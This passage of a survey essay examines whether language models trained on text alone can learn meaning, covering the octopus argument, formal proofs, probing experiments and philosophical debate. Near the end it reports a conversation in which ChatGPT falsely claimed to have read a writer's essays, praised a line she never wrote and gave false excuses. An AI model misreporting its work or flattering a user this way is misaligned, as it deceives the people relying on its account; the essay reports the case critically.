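The paper claims that a system trained only on form can't learn meaning, and that its behaviour will reveal this because it "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". Julian Michael, who later led the 2022 survey of NLP researchers, gives the most careful analysis of how these two claims fit together in *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020). He quotes Koller as saying, in an online discussion at the conference, that unrestricted communication will eventually expose such a system.

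The specific predictions now look wrong. Current chatbots give sound advice about the bear, such as not to run, and to fight back with the sticks if a black bear attacks. They can also usually work out the output of a short, unfamiliar Java program by going through it line by line, without running it. These successes are only indirect evidence about learning from form, since developers also train the models on images, people's ratings, and whether the models' code works.

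Arithmetic is a clearer case. Bender and Koller's paper came out in July 2020. Later that month, Michael reported that the blogger Gwern Branwen had got correct answers to sums, along with passable advice about the bear, from GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, which was trained only to predict text. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, also cites a 2023 experiment in which Nayoung Lee and colleagues taught small networks to add whole numbers. Bender and Koller were therefore wrong to claim that arithmetic was beyond "any pure LM".

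The claim about behaviour therefore failed as a prediction, in cases its proponents had chosen. One can still hold that some test would expose a system trained only on form. As Michael notes, no list of successes could refute that view, but we can no longer use it to predict how such a system will behave.

The claim about meaning can be kept even if the system never fails. Bender and Koller say that the system will fail *because* it can't connect its words to the world. If lacking that connection guarantees failure, then a system that never failed would have to have the connection. But someone can consistently reject the guarantee and say that a system might pass every test without having learned M, which is what Searle thought about his room. Anyone who takes this position can't use a model's mistakes as evidence for the claim about meaning.

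Michael's defense is roughly that the octopus is an illustration, not a test. He quotes Bender's remark that the point is to show what is missing from O's input, not really to say when O could fool A. He also notes that Branwen had to word his prompts carefully, and that half-remembering official advice about bears is different from imagining A's situation and thinking of a way out. Users no longer need to word their prompts so carefully. The worry that a model is only half-remembering is still fair for questions about bears, which people have written about at length, but much less so for questions about a program somebody wrote this morning.

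Michael is equally critical of the evidence from GPT-2. The octopus was trained on B's replies and had to produce B's replies, whereas GPT-2 was trained on web pages and had to produce a likely web page. A page that opens with a bear chasing Robinson is probably a silly story. Michael also cites Allyson Ettinger's test of another model, BERT, which had to fill in the blank in "A robin is not a ___". Its first two choices were "robin" and "bird". BERT may not have understood "not", but its task was to supply the word a writer would have put there, and writers have many purposes besides stating plain truths. A model could know the truth about robins and still do badly if the prompt doesn't elicit it.

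Both authors still hold the claim about meaning. Koller (2026), in *LLMs for language and reasoning*, is impressed by the text and code that LLMs produce but argues that the way they are trained can't, in principle, lead to human-level understanding. In the outline of a 2024 talk, *Meaning making with artificial agents, synthetic media, and pollution*, Bender writes that artificial agents have "at best limited capacity for communicative intent". She also debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI in public about whether chatbots understand, an event described in the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025).

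### Learning about what you can't see

An obvious objection to Bender and Koller is that their definition of meaning guarantees their conclusion. If meaning is a link to something outside language, then a system that has only language lacks it. They answer that they made the definition as general as they could, and that an account without the link would leave out a core function of language, conveying what people intend.

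This reply overstates what follows from the definition. The definition makes meaning a relation to something the system never observes, but learners often find out about things they never observe. Suppose someone has only a shop's record of how many umbrellas it sold each day: 2, 1, 2, 14, 17, 15, 1, 2. There seem to be two kinds of day, and a longer record would show how often one kind follows the other. Statisticians call the kind of day a latent variable, one that affects the data without appearing in them. The record can't show that the busy days are wet, but the person could learn this by looking out of the window on one of them.

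Michael makes this argument with hidden Markov models. He suggests measuring how many bits of information the learner got from the record and how many more it needs to attach the right labels. In the umbrella example, it needs one more bit. He admits that the example favors the learner, which knows from the start what sort of hidden pattern to look for.

Guerzhoy thinks a preference for simple theories could do that job. He compares the octopus to the early astronomers, who tracked the planets without knowing why they moved as they did. They made Earth-centred models fit by adding circles to circles. The best of these models predicted the planets' positions better than Copernicus's first models did, but Copernicus's theory was simpler and closer to the truth. Similarly, O could consider every theory of what A and B might be talking about and keep the simplest one that explains their messages.

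The comparison has two problems. Astronomers could point at Mars before they had any theory of it, but O can't point at a coconut. Simplicity also can't help O choose between theories that are equally simple. If he took "left" to mean right and "right" to mean left, he would predict almost all the messages just as well. The best version of Bender and Koller's argument seems to be that text may rule out nearly every theory of what the words mean and still leave a few that no further text could separate.

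Bender and Koller say only that the amount of text doesn't matter, since O may listen for as long as he likes. They also think that he couldn't keep passing as a person without learning meaning, because people always have new things to say and he would have to memorise infinitely many messages and replies. This assumes that memorising is the only alternative to learning meaning, but someone who knows how to carry digits can add numbers whose sum she has never seen. Søgaard points out that most LLMs can memorise only a small fraction of their training text, so they must predict the rest in some other way. He thinks this other way has to involve semantics, but that doesn't follow from limited memory alone, because rules of spelling and grammar also save memory.

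### Code that contains its own answers

The Java example had a flaw, which colleagues pointed out before the paper appeared. Public code is full of unit tests, which are short checks that a function gives the right result. A programmer testing a function called `triple` might add the line `assertEquals(triple(14), 42)`, which reports an error if the result isn't 42. Training data that includes such lines therefore pairs inputs with outputs.

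Bender and Koller concede that a system could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from unit tests, but they say its developer would have to equip it to identify and interpret them. The system would then have partial grounding as well as form, because the tests would link programs to their results. Michael replies that ordinary training is enough. To predict the 42 that follows `assertEquals(triple(14),`, a model that hasn't memorised the line has to work out what the function returns, and no one needs to label the line as a test. He does see a risk that programmers choose test cases in a biased way, in which case the model might be unable to separate their habits from the rules of Java.

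Labelled data raise the same issue. Some datasets mark whether one sentence follows from another, and Bender and Koller say that their argument doesn't apply to a model trained on these, because the labels go beyond form. People online write "tl;dr" before a summary, and developers have used it to get summaries from a model. Bender and Koller are unsure whether this also goes beyond form. They suggest that the model may learn to find summaries without understanding them, or that declaring that the letters stand for a summary may give it more than form.

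Each of these concessions is reasonable, but together they leave the argument with very little to apply to. Web pages already contain summaries marked "tl;dr", quizzes with answer keys, and programs followed by the errors they caused. If these are more than form, no LLM has trained on form alone. Bender and Koller clearly meant their conclusion to cover real systems, since they name BERT as one that doesn't learn meaning. For it to cover such systems, they must count what is on the web as form, and then the unit tests count against their conclusion.

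### Partly underwater and partly on land

Bender and Koller never denied that text carries information about the world. They say that language models learn "some reflection of meaning", and they admit that accurate translation learned without any paired texts would seem to contradict their conclusion. The dispute is about how far that reflection counts as understanding.

Michael takes colour words as his example. Suppose that O has worked out from the messages where every colour word falls on three scales: light to dark, warm to cool, and saturated to washed out. He does not know what the ends of these scales look like. One day he follows the cable to the shore, and A shows him something light, something dark, something warm and so on. He can now pick out lavender, although nobody has ever shown it to him. Michael concludes that O must have learned what "lavender" means "partly underwater,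 and partly on land".

Bender came close to agreeing. She wrote in the conference discussion that the patterns of language contain a lot of information, and that a learner with a "toe hold" somewhere could in principle use them to get a long way. Michael concludes that the claim about meaning should be narrower. In his view, some part of meaning, perhaps a small one, can't be learned from text, but the rest can. He adds that even that part might come from assumptions built into any learning system, such as the assumption that different words tend to stand for different things.

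Whether this saves or defeats the original argument depends on the question being asked. If the question is how far text could give a machine what a person needs to understand English, a missing toehold hardly matters. If the question is whether the machine's words are connected to anything, the toehold is decisive, because until A shows O something light, O cannot connect any of his colour words to a colour he could recognise. Bender and Koller wrote as though the answer to the second question settled the first.

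Text is also an uneven record of the world. People tend to mention what is unusual, so "black sheep" is a common phrase and "pigs fly" may well be more common than "pigs walk". Because O can only listen and not experiment, he may also mistake correlation for causation, and his predictions will then go wrong when circumstances change, for example when bears appear.

### Guessing who is writing

Text reflects its writers as well as the things they write about. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a system has to infer something about the writers to predict text well. This bears directly on Bender and Koller's claim that a system can't learn writers' intentions from text alone.

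He models a writer as having beliefs B and desires D, which lead to a communicative intention I with probability p(I | B, D). The intention then leads to an utterance U with probability p(U | I). Training data contain only U. But the same writer produces a whole document, so the first half carries information about B, D and I, which helps predict the second half. For example, someone who writes that there is overwhelming evidence that vegetables are sentient probably has other unusual opinions.

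Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, another third believe a different set, and the rest believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article consists of ten statements by a single author, and nothing in it identifies the author's group.

The gain from guessing what the author believes is easy to calculate if the two sets are the same size and don't overlap. Before an article begins, each statement has a 1/2 chance of coming from set 1. If the first statement is from set 1, the author can't believe only set 2, and is twice as likely to believe only set 1 as to believe both sets. The chance that the next statement is from set 1 rises to 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2, or 5/6. After five such statements in a row it is over 98%, whereas for a model that ignored authors it would still be 1/2.

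Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles. When it generated new ones, 31% were consistent with the beliefs of the first group, 33% with those of the second, and 36% only with an author who believes everything. A simple classifier given the network's internal state at the fifth token could identify the author's type in 98% of articles it hadn't seen. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first group, 89% of its output was of that group's type. So the network had encoded the author's type, and this encoding affected the text it generated.

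He finds something similar in work on real text. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. The activity of a single unit predicted with 92% accuracy whether a film review was positive or negative, and forcing that activity up or down made the network write praise or complaints. Stephanie Lin and colleagues gave language models questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of the answers were truthful. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when it contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts gave information about the questions. Michael had doubted that a language model distinguishes true statements from statements that encyclopedias or news reports often make. The result suggests that a model can distinguish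 between the kinds of people who might make a statement, but it doesn't remove that doubt.

Andreas claims no more than this. He says that the network in his experiment clearly isn't an agent with communicative intentions, since its apparent beliefs change from one article to the next, and that the studies of real models find only limited aspects of belief and intention. His results also fall short of recovering i from e in Bender and Koller's sense. His network learned which statements go together, but nothing in the experiment connected "cats are mammals" with cats. Someone in the Thai library might likewise learn to sort letters into angry and friendly ones, and even to continue them in the same tone, without finding out what anybody was angry about.

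## What have proofs and small controlled experiments shown about learning meaning from text?

Nobody can say exactly what the octopus would know after a thousand years on the cable, because nobody can write down everything that English sentences mean. Several groups of researchers have therefore used languages small enough that they know the value of every expression and control everything the learner sees. They can then prove what a learner could work out, or train a network and check what it has learned.

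### What equations alone can teach

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied how much a learner could work out from unlimited evidence about whether two expressions have the same value. A unit test such as `assertEquals(triple(14), 42)` provides evidence of this kind. In their model, the learner picks any two expressions and a context (the text around them), and an "assertion oracle" returns "yes" if the expressions have the same value there and "no" if they don't. This gives the learner an advantage over a real model, which can't choose what evidence its training data contains.

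The learner's task is *emulation*. One program, which can consult the oracle, turns each expression into a representation. A second program, which can't, takes two representations and a context, and must always decide correctly whether the expressions have the same value in that context.

Whether this is possible depends on a property called *strong transparency*. A language is strongly transparent if each expression has the same value in every context where it can occur. Sums of whole numbers are strongly transparent because 2+6 is always 8. A programming language with variables isn't, because the value of x+6 depends on whether an earlier line set x to 2 or to 5.

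Merrill and colleagues proved that emulation is possible for all strongly transparent languages, using a simple method. To represent an expression, the emulator goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until the oracle confirms that one has the same value as the expression, then records that string's position. The search always ends because the expression itself is among the strings. Two expressions get the same position exactly when they have the same value.

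Suppose a language has only the digits 1 to 9 and a plus sign, and the list begins 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4. For 2+2, the oracle returns "no" five times and then "yes" for 4, the sixth string, so 2+2 gets the number 6. The sum 1+3 also gets 6, so the other program finds that the two numbers match and correctly decides that the sums are equal.

Neither program has added anything, and 6 isn't the value of either sum. Emulation captures which expressions have the same value, but not what that value is. It therefore belongs to inferential semantics and doesn't address reference. Merrill and colleagues accept that an ungrounded system lacks reference. They were disputing Bender and Koller's stronger claim that such a system couldn't even emulate understanding.

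### The secret number

When values depend on context, emulation can become impossible. Merrill and colleagues proved this with a family of languages that differ only in a secret number M. Each program in these languages contains a written number n and a function, `leq()`, which returns `True` if n is less than M and `False` otherwise. The learner has to represent `leq()` and `True` so that the other program can tell, for every n, whether they have the same value.

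M can be any whole number or infinity. If it is infinite, `leq()` is always true. Suppose a learner of this language tries values of n up to 1,000, gets "yes" each time, and settles on its representations. If M had been 1,001, the learner would have got the same replies and settled on the same representations. But when n is 5,000, `leq()` is true in the first language and false in the second, so the learner must be wrong about one of them. Asking more questions doesn't help, because M could always be one more than the largest n the learner has tried.

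The proof rules out only a single method that never makes a mistake on any language in an infinite family. If n could not exceed a million, about twenty well-chosen questions would be enough. A person with only the oracle would fail in the same way as a machine, so the proof doesn't identify anything that people have and text-trained systems lack. Either would be helped by being told M, which Merrill and colleagues compare to a cryptographic key. They say they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect English to be harder than code.

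Half of this work is a proof that a learner with enough assertions *can* emulate a language. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) therefore gives Bender and Koller too much credit by presenting the work as the formal version of their claim.

The proof also assumes that the assertions are consistent with one another. If they come from many authors with conflicting beliefs, and nothing marks who asserted what, even an unlimited number of assertions may not be enough to determine which expressions are equivalent. Text on the web fits this description fairly well. But the network in Andreas's experiment learned to sort articles by what their authors believed, so a learner may sometimes be able to infer the missing information.

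A newer proof is about communicative intention rather than conventional meaning. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, consider a listener who has a speaker's words but not the situation. They measure the listener's uncertainty about the intention in bits, written H, and split it in two:

H(intention | words) = H(intention | words, situation) + I(intention; situation | words)

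The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who shared the speaker's situation. The last term is the uncertainty that only the situation can clear up. Suppose half the people who say "It's cold in here" want the window shut, half are just reporting the temperature, and the situation always makes clear which they mean. Then the first term is zero and the last is one bit. Someone who has only the words can guess the meaning correctly at most half the time, however much text they have read.

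The same limit applies to a person who hears the sentence through a wall. Cheng and Cotterell also count the earlier conversation as part of the situation, and a chatbot receives that. The limit is therefore most severe for isolated sentences and weakens as people write down more of the situation.

### Two small logics

Real networks train on whatever text they get, not by questioning an oracle that can answer anything. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tested whether such networks could emulate a transparent language. They used a logic with the symbols T (true) and F (false), plus "and", "or" and "not". They trained networks from scratch on 819.2 million equations between compound expressions, such as (T and F) = (F or F). No equation had a bare T or F on either side, so the networks never saw the value of an expression stated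 outright.

They then kept the grammar the same but changed the language so that values depended on context. In the altered version, (not T) makes any T in the neighbouring part of the expression false. For example, ((not T) or T) is true in ordinary logic but false in the altered language.

Wu and colleagues used two tests. In the first, they froze the network and trained a *probe*, a small classifier that receives only the network's internal states, to decide whether two unseen expressions were equivalent. In the second, they had the network itself fill a gap, as in "expression = (T and _)". They tried a network like GPT-2 and a *masked* network like BERT, which predicts hidden tokens from the text on both sides. Random guessing would score 50% throughout.

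| Network and test | Transparent logic | Context-dependent logic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style, probe | 98.8% | 79.9% |
| GPT-2-style, filling the gap | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| Masked, probe | 50.1% | 49.5% |
| Masked, filling the gap | 95.4% | 50.4% |

So training on form was enough for a network to work out the values of expressions it had never seen, and dependence on context made this harder but not always impossible. The 91.1% is an average over five kinds of gap, and the results varied widely among them. The networks still had no way to learn which symbol stands for truth, the same trouble that O, the octopus, had with "left" and "right". If T meant false, F meant true, and "and" and "or" traded places, every equation in the transparent training data would still be correct.

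The success also depended on training data that included statements such as a = a. When the researchers trained the GPT-2-style network only on equations a = b, the probe scored 50.5%. Adding a = a and b = b for each pair raised this to 92.7%, and adding b = a as well raised it to 98.8%. The network apparently needed these examples to learn what the equals sign does. English text contains few such examples, because people hardly ever write sentences like "Corgis are corgis". Wu and colleagues leave open whether a small proportion of them would be enough.

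For a test in English, Wu and colleagues chose belief reports and similar sentences. Superman is Clark Kent, but "Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero" can be true while "Lois Lane believes Clark Kent is a hero" is false. They proved that a language with such contexts can't be strongly transparent if a sentence's meaning depends only on the meanings of its parts. If the two names had the same fixed meaning everywhere, swapping them could never change the sentence's meaning.

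In each of their test pairs, one sentence used a name and the other used a description. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" count as equivalent. "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" don't, since she may not know that he went to space. Probes on the largest versions of GPT-2 and BERT got every pair right, but a probe could do that just by detecting verbs like "wants". So the researchers joined the two kinds of clause, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin", and changed the wording of only one clause. Accuracy fell to 50.4% for GPT-2 and 51.0% for BERT.

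Wu and colleagues conclude that these models don't represent the distinction. But their probe also scored at chance on the masked network that filled 95.4% of the gaps correctly, so a failed probe may mean only that the information is stored in a form the probe can't use. They also compared the internal states for the two sentences directly, without a probe, and again found no sign of the distinction. Both models date from 2018 and 2019, and the researchers report that further training with labelled examples can potentially teach models the distinction.

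### Entailment from what people bother to say

Many people try to be truthful, informative and brief when they write English. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that these habits leave traces of *entailment* in text. One sentence entails another when the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second.

In the simplest case, speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Suppose there are only three sentences, "John has at least two cats", "John has at least one cat" and "John exists", and that speakers are equally likely to think he has no cats, one or two. Anyone who says "at least two" believes all three sentences, so their next sentence is "at least one" a third of the time and "at least two" a third of the time. After saying "at least one", speakers repeat it 43% of the time and say "at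 least two" only 13% of the time. For speakers like these, x entails y exactly when y is as likely to follow x as x is to follow itself. Someone could therefore use the frequencies to work out that "at least two" entails "at least one" without knowing what a cat is.

Real speakers avoid repeating themselves, so hardly anyone adds "I have a cat" after "I have two cats". For speakers who weigh how much a sentence tells the listener against the effort of producing it, the proof gives a more complicated test of whether sentence x entails sentence y. The test compares how likely y is after x with how likely y is after y itself. If y is equally redundant in both places, then x entails y. An erratum adds that the test can give the same result when y almost contradicts x.

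The proof assumes a model that has every probability exactly right. Estimating the probabilities by counting would take about 10 billion sentences for four-word sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and about ten million times as many for ten-word sentences. A neural network doesn't have to count, because it can generalise from similar sentences. But the test depends on the probability that someone says the same thing twice in a row, and people do this so rarely that training does little to make the network's estimate accurate.

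Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on models from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using standard collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. The scores separated entailed from non-entailed pairs well above chance, and models that predicted text better generally separated them better. But on the broad collections, an entailed sentence was more likely to follow, whereas the theory implied that it should be less likely. The theory's prediction held only in some special cases, such as sentences built on "and" and "or".

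To find out why, the researchers looked at what people write. Depending on the source, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed logically from the five before them. If speakers always avoided redundancy, the figure would be well under 0.01%. Most of the redundant sentences were repetitions, summaries or conclusions. For example, one reviewer complained of finding a lemon in his beer, then added that it was a lemon, not an orange.

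This is evidence that the models' probabilities carry information about entailment, but not that they do so for the reason given in the proof. A sentence that follows from another tends to share its topic and many of its words, and that overlap could make it more likely whether or not the model detects the entailment. The researchers did better than a baseline that used sentence length, but that doesn't rule out this explanation.

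### A robot in a grid

Programs are a cleaner test, because a computer can work out exactly what each one does. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) used Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. The paper's version has five commands: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up.

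Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs, each with six to ten commands for a robot on a grid. Each training text gave five pairs of grids, showing the world before and after the program ran, and then the program. The grids were written as text, with one token for each of the 64 squares. The data never showed where the robot was partway through a program. Jin and Rinard trained a network with 350 million weights only to predict the next token. By the end of training, when given pairs of grids it hadn't seen, the network wrote a program that turned each "before" grid into its "after" grid 92.4% of the time.

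To test whether the network kept track of the robot as it wrote, Jin and Rinard trained probes to recover three facts from the network's internal states after each command: which way the robot was facing, how far it had moved from its starting point, and whether there was an obstacle in front of it. Average accuracy ranged from 63.2% for the simplest probe to 82.3% for the most powerful.

A probe could be highly accurate because it has learned to run the commands itself, while the network stores only the starting grid and a list of commands. To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the network's internal states but changed what the commands meant. They worked out where the robot would have gone under the new meanings and trained new probes to recover that from the same states. If the network stored only the grid and the list, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the old ones.

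| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | Commands reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The probes always did best with the real meanings, so the network stored more than a list, but it is hard to say how much more. Reshuffling the meanings gave the bigger drops, but it also left four of the five commands turning the robot, up from two, and that may be harder to follow. Swapping left and right is a fairer comparison, and it gave drops of 1.7 to 5.9 points. Those drops may understate what the network stored, though, because a probe that finds the robot's real path can often reflect it to get the swapped one. The gap between real and swapped meanings also grew as the network got better at writing programs, as one would expect if tracking the robot helped it write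 them.

Memorization can't explain all of these results. The training data had no program shorter than six commands, yet the probes could also recover the robot's state after one to five commands. The results were weaker when Jin and Rinard blanked out the "after" grids and gave the network a program to read. In that test, the most powerful probe recovered the state one command back 82.5% of the time, but the probe for swapped meanings was right 82.4% of the time.

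The pairs of grids arguably count as grounding. Bender and Koller define a program's meaning as its function from inputs to outputs, and each training text contained five samples of that function, so they can say that the data included meaning as well as form. But they were mistaken to think that a developer would have to equip the network to interpret such samples, since Jin and Rinard did nothing of the kind.

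By that definition, the grids ground the programs. They link the commands to something outside the programming language, which is all a language about grids needs. They don't link anything to a robot, because the grids are strings of tokens, and a network trained on them would be the same if no robot had ever existed. The corresponding claim about English would be that when people describe a situation and then its outcome, a model may infer the steps they left out. That would be a considerable achievement, but it wouldn't connect the model to anything outside the text.

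### One token for the thing, another for the word

A more recent experiment, reported in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Shuyu Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), puts a stand-in for the world into the training data and looks inside the network for a link between that stand-in and words. The researchers trained small networks on transcripts of children talking with adults, which include notes on what was going on, such as a child taking a book from her mother. They gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for when it occurs in a note and one for when somebody says it. The networks therefore started with nothing connecting "book" in a note to "book" in speech.

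They then tested the networks on new scenes. In one, a note reports that a child asked for a new book, and the child says "I love this". The test measured how much more surprising the spoken token "book" was to the network as the next word when the note mentioned a toy instead. Over 100 nouns, the matching note made the right word steadily less surprising as training went on. At first, the benefit was greatest for words whose two tokens often appeared near each other in the training data. Later that correlation weakened while the benefit kept growing, so how often the tokens appeared near each other doesn't fully explain it.

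The researchers traced the effect to particular attention heads, several of which work side by side in each layer. The important heads were mostly in layers 7 and 8 of a 12-layer network, and they carried information from the token in the note to the position just before the spoken word. When the researchers switched these heads off, average surprisal (the network's loss on the right word) rose from 4.77 to 5.62, which makes the word roughly half as likely. Switching off the same number of other heads in the same layers left it at 4.76. This is stronger evidence than a probe because it shows that the network *uses* the link.

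Transformers, the architecture behind most LLMs, learned the link, and so did Mamba-2, a newer design that processes text in sequence. LSTMs, an older kind of network, didn't. An LSTM compresses the text so far into a running summary, and the researchers think it fails because it can't retrieve a particular earlier token. Whether a model learns from paired data therefore depends on its architecture as well as on the data.

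"Ground" here means the token in the note. A person who could see the book chose that token, but the network gets one symbol and learns that it goes with another, much as a reader of a bilingual dictionary might. Wu and colleagues concede that this part of the work can be viewed as a study of "symbol binding", or how symbols become connected to one another. Harnad, by contrast, wanted symbols connected through the senses to what they stand for.

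A second version of the experiment came closer to that by replacing the notes with photographs, processed by a vision system trained only on images, and the words with conversations about those photographs. The benefit was smaller, but the researchers again found heads that carried information from the relevant part of the picture to the word, and switching them off again made the right word less likely. Here the input does depend on light from an actual book. The network also trained on photographs paired with conversations about them, however. O never had that kind of help, and Bender and Koller always accepted that it might teach meaning.

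## Can a sentence mean something if nobody intended anything by it?

Those proofs and experiments were about what a network can learn, which is a separate question from what its sentences mean. The sentences in a road atlas mean something, although an atlas learns nothing. When a chatbot writes "Madrid is the capital of Spain", most people would call the sentence true, and a sentence has to mean something to be true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the chatbot's sentence means nothing. Their premises are that a sentence has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions, and that LLMs don't have those intentions.

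### Bats, glasses and boots

The case for the first premise starts with ambiguous sentences. For example, Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window". She believes it's the animal, but everyone else can see that it's a cricket bat. Her listeners will naturally take her to mean the cricket bat, yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If that's right, her intention helps to settle what "bat" means here, and her listeners' interpretation doesn't override it.

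Pronouns work in a similar way. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" most naturally refers to Maya. But if Sita has poor eyesight and needs her red glasses to see far away, "she" could easily refer to Sita. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a five-year-old who stands 130 cm if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, and false if she is comparing him with people in general. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, only the speaker's intention determines what she has said in such cases, so nothing determines it when an LLM produces the same words. They make an exception for a model that picks up the comparison from the user's prompt.

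Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that even an unambiguous sentence means nothing unless the speaker's intention determines which conventions apply to it, so an LLM without such intentions could not produce one meaningfully. Marks and sounds have no meaning of their own, and people could have adopted endlessly many conventions for using them. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but can be about the back of a car in British English. They think Sita's intention determines which conventions apply when she says it. Her control over what her words mean is limited, because among Canadians in Toronto she has no reason to think anyone would understand her to be talking about a car.

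They don't require Sita to think about conventions while she talks. She has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and she counts as intending to talk about the animal because a thought containing the first concept led her to speak, a standard that small children can meet.

The examples suggest that a chatbot's sentence can be undecided between two meanings, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye's general argument concludes that it is meaningless. An undecided sentence still has more meaning than a random squiggle. A chatbot's "boot" might mean a shoe or part of a car, but nobody would suggest that it might mean a kind of soup. To reach their conclusion, Hattiangadi and Schoubye need the claim that only an intention can make the conventions of English apply to a string of letters. The obvious alternative is that the string's history can do this, since the chatbot got "boot"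 from people who were using it in one of those two ways.

Externalists, who think that reference depends partly on history and community, make that proposal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to her pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor when she calls the animal, although the name reached her through the usual chain of speakers. To refer to him, she would have to intend to use the name as those speakers did. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also point out that millions of people share the name "Muhammad". If an LLM's "Muhammad" refers to whoever was the main source of the name in its training data, then a chatbot telling some other Muhammad his credit score might be referring to the boxer Muhammad Ali.

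Their reply to internalists, who locate meaning in the role a word's concept plays in a person's reasoning, uses the word "and" as an example. An LLM might follow the logical rules for "and", inferring the combination from two sentences and each sentence from the combination. But a simple electrical circuit can follow the same pattern with high and low voltages, and the circuit isn't talking about anything. They conclude that the pattern gives "and" its meaning only if the things it joins are already meaningful, and they say an LLM's sentences aren't. That last claim assumes the conclusion of their main argument, and an internalist who thinks the joined sentences also get their meaning from their roles has no reason to grant it.

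### Learning from meaningless sentences

If chatbots' answers mean nothing, it's strange that people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this with the example of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to spell "A bat is stuck in the window". Sita, who sees the trail, can't help reading it. She treats it as though a competent English speaker had written it, even though she knows nobody did. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call what she reads into it *ersatz meaning*.

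Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat is a mammal that can fly. She takes "bat" to mean the animal because that reading fits her question and is likely to teach her something true. On this view, she has chosen the interpretation most useful to her, since the chatbot had no intended meaning for her to work out.

Lederman and Mahowald used a photocopier to show how a mindless machine can produce meaningful text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, because the machine preserves what Carson wrote. But they deny that LLMs preserve meaning. They imagine a community that speaks English\*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on ours.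 They conclude that an LLM's output isn't sensitive to what the words mean.

But a photocopier in that community would also make the same marks on the paper. Since Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are meaningful, this kind of insensitivity can't make an LLM's sentences meaningless. They would have to base their argument on the difference between copying a text and recombining its words.

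### The essays ChatGPT had not read

In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published screenshots of a conversation in which she asked ChatGPT to help her choose some of her essays to show a literary agent. When she asked how it would know which were strongest, it answered "by reading them, the same way an editor or agent would". She sent a link, and it called the essay "a stunning piece", although it had not retrieved the text. Later she asked whether it was really reading her work, since it hadn't mentioned Madonna or Instagram. It said it was reading every word, and praised a line about Instagram that she had never written. When she pointed this out, it apologised and said it could usually read pieces on one website but had more trouble with another, although it hadn't read her essays on either site.

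In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) use this conversation to argue that the outputs have their ordinary meanings. To say that ChatGPT invented a quotation, a critic has to read its sentence as meaning that Guinzburg wrote a certain line. Two standard complaints about chatbots also make sense only if the outputs mean something. "Hallucination" is the presentation of plausible falsehoods as fact, and "sycophancy" is a tendency to agree with users or flatter them even when they are wrong.

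Someone who believes in ersatz meaning can paraphrase all this by saying that ChatGPT produced a string that would have been a lie if a person had written it. Stone and Stojnić admit that such paraphrases are possible but object that they are cumbersome, which is a drawback but doesn't refute the view. The conversation is a bigger problem for the rule that readers choose the most useful interpretation. Guinzburg was right to take "I am actually reading them" literally and conclude that it was false. The conventions of English easily pick out that reading as the right one, but it isn't obvious how usefulness does.

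Stone and Stojnić say that three claims can't all be true:

1. Chatbots' sentences are meaningful.
2. Sentences are meaningful only if whoever produces them has communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give up the first. Stone and Stojnić give up the second. They call meaning "a low bar" and hold that a sentence can have meaning even if its producer has no mind. They leave aside whether the chatbot itself means anything by the sentence. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever give up the third, and hold that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent.

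### Saying what you did not have in mind

Their argument against the second claim uses an example from human speech. A doctor points at Room 9 and tells a nurse that the patient there should have her medication in two hours. He intends Mary to have it at six o'clock. But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and his watch stopped an hour ago, so the nurse gives the medication to Jane at seven. The nurse can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions, although the doctor intended something else.

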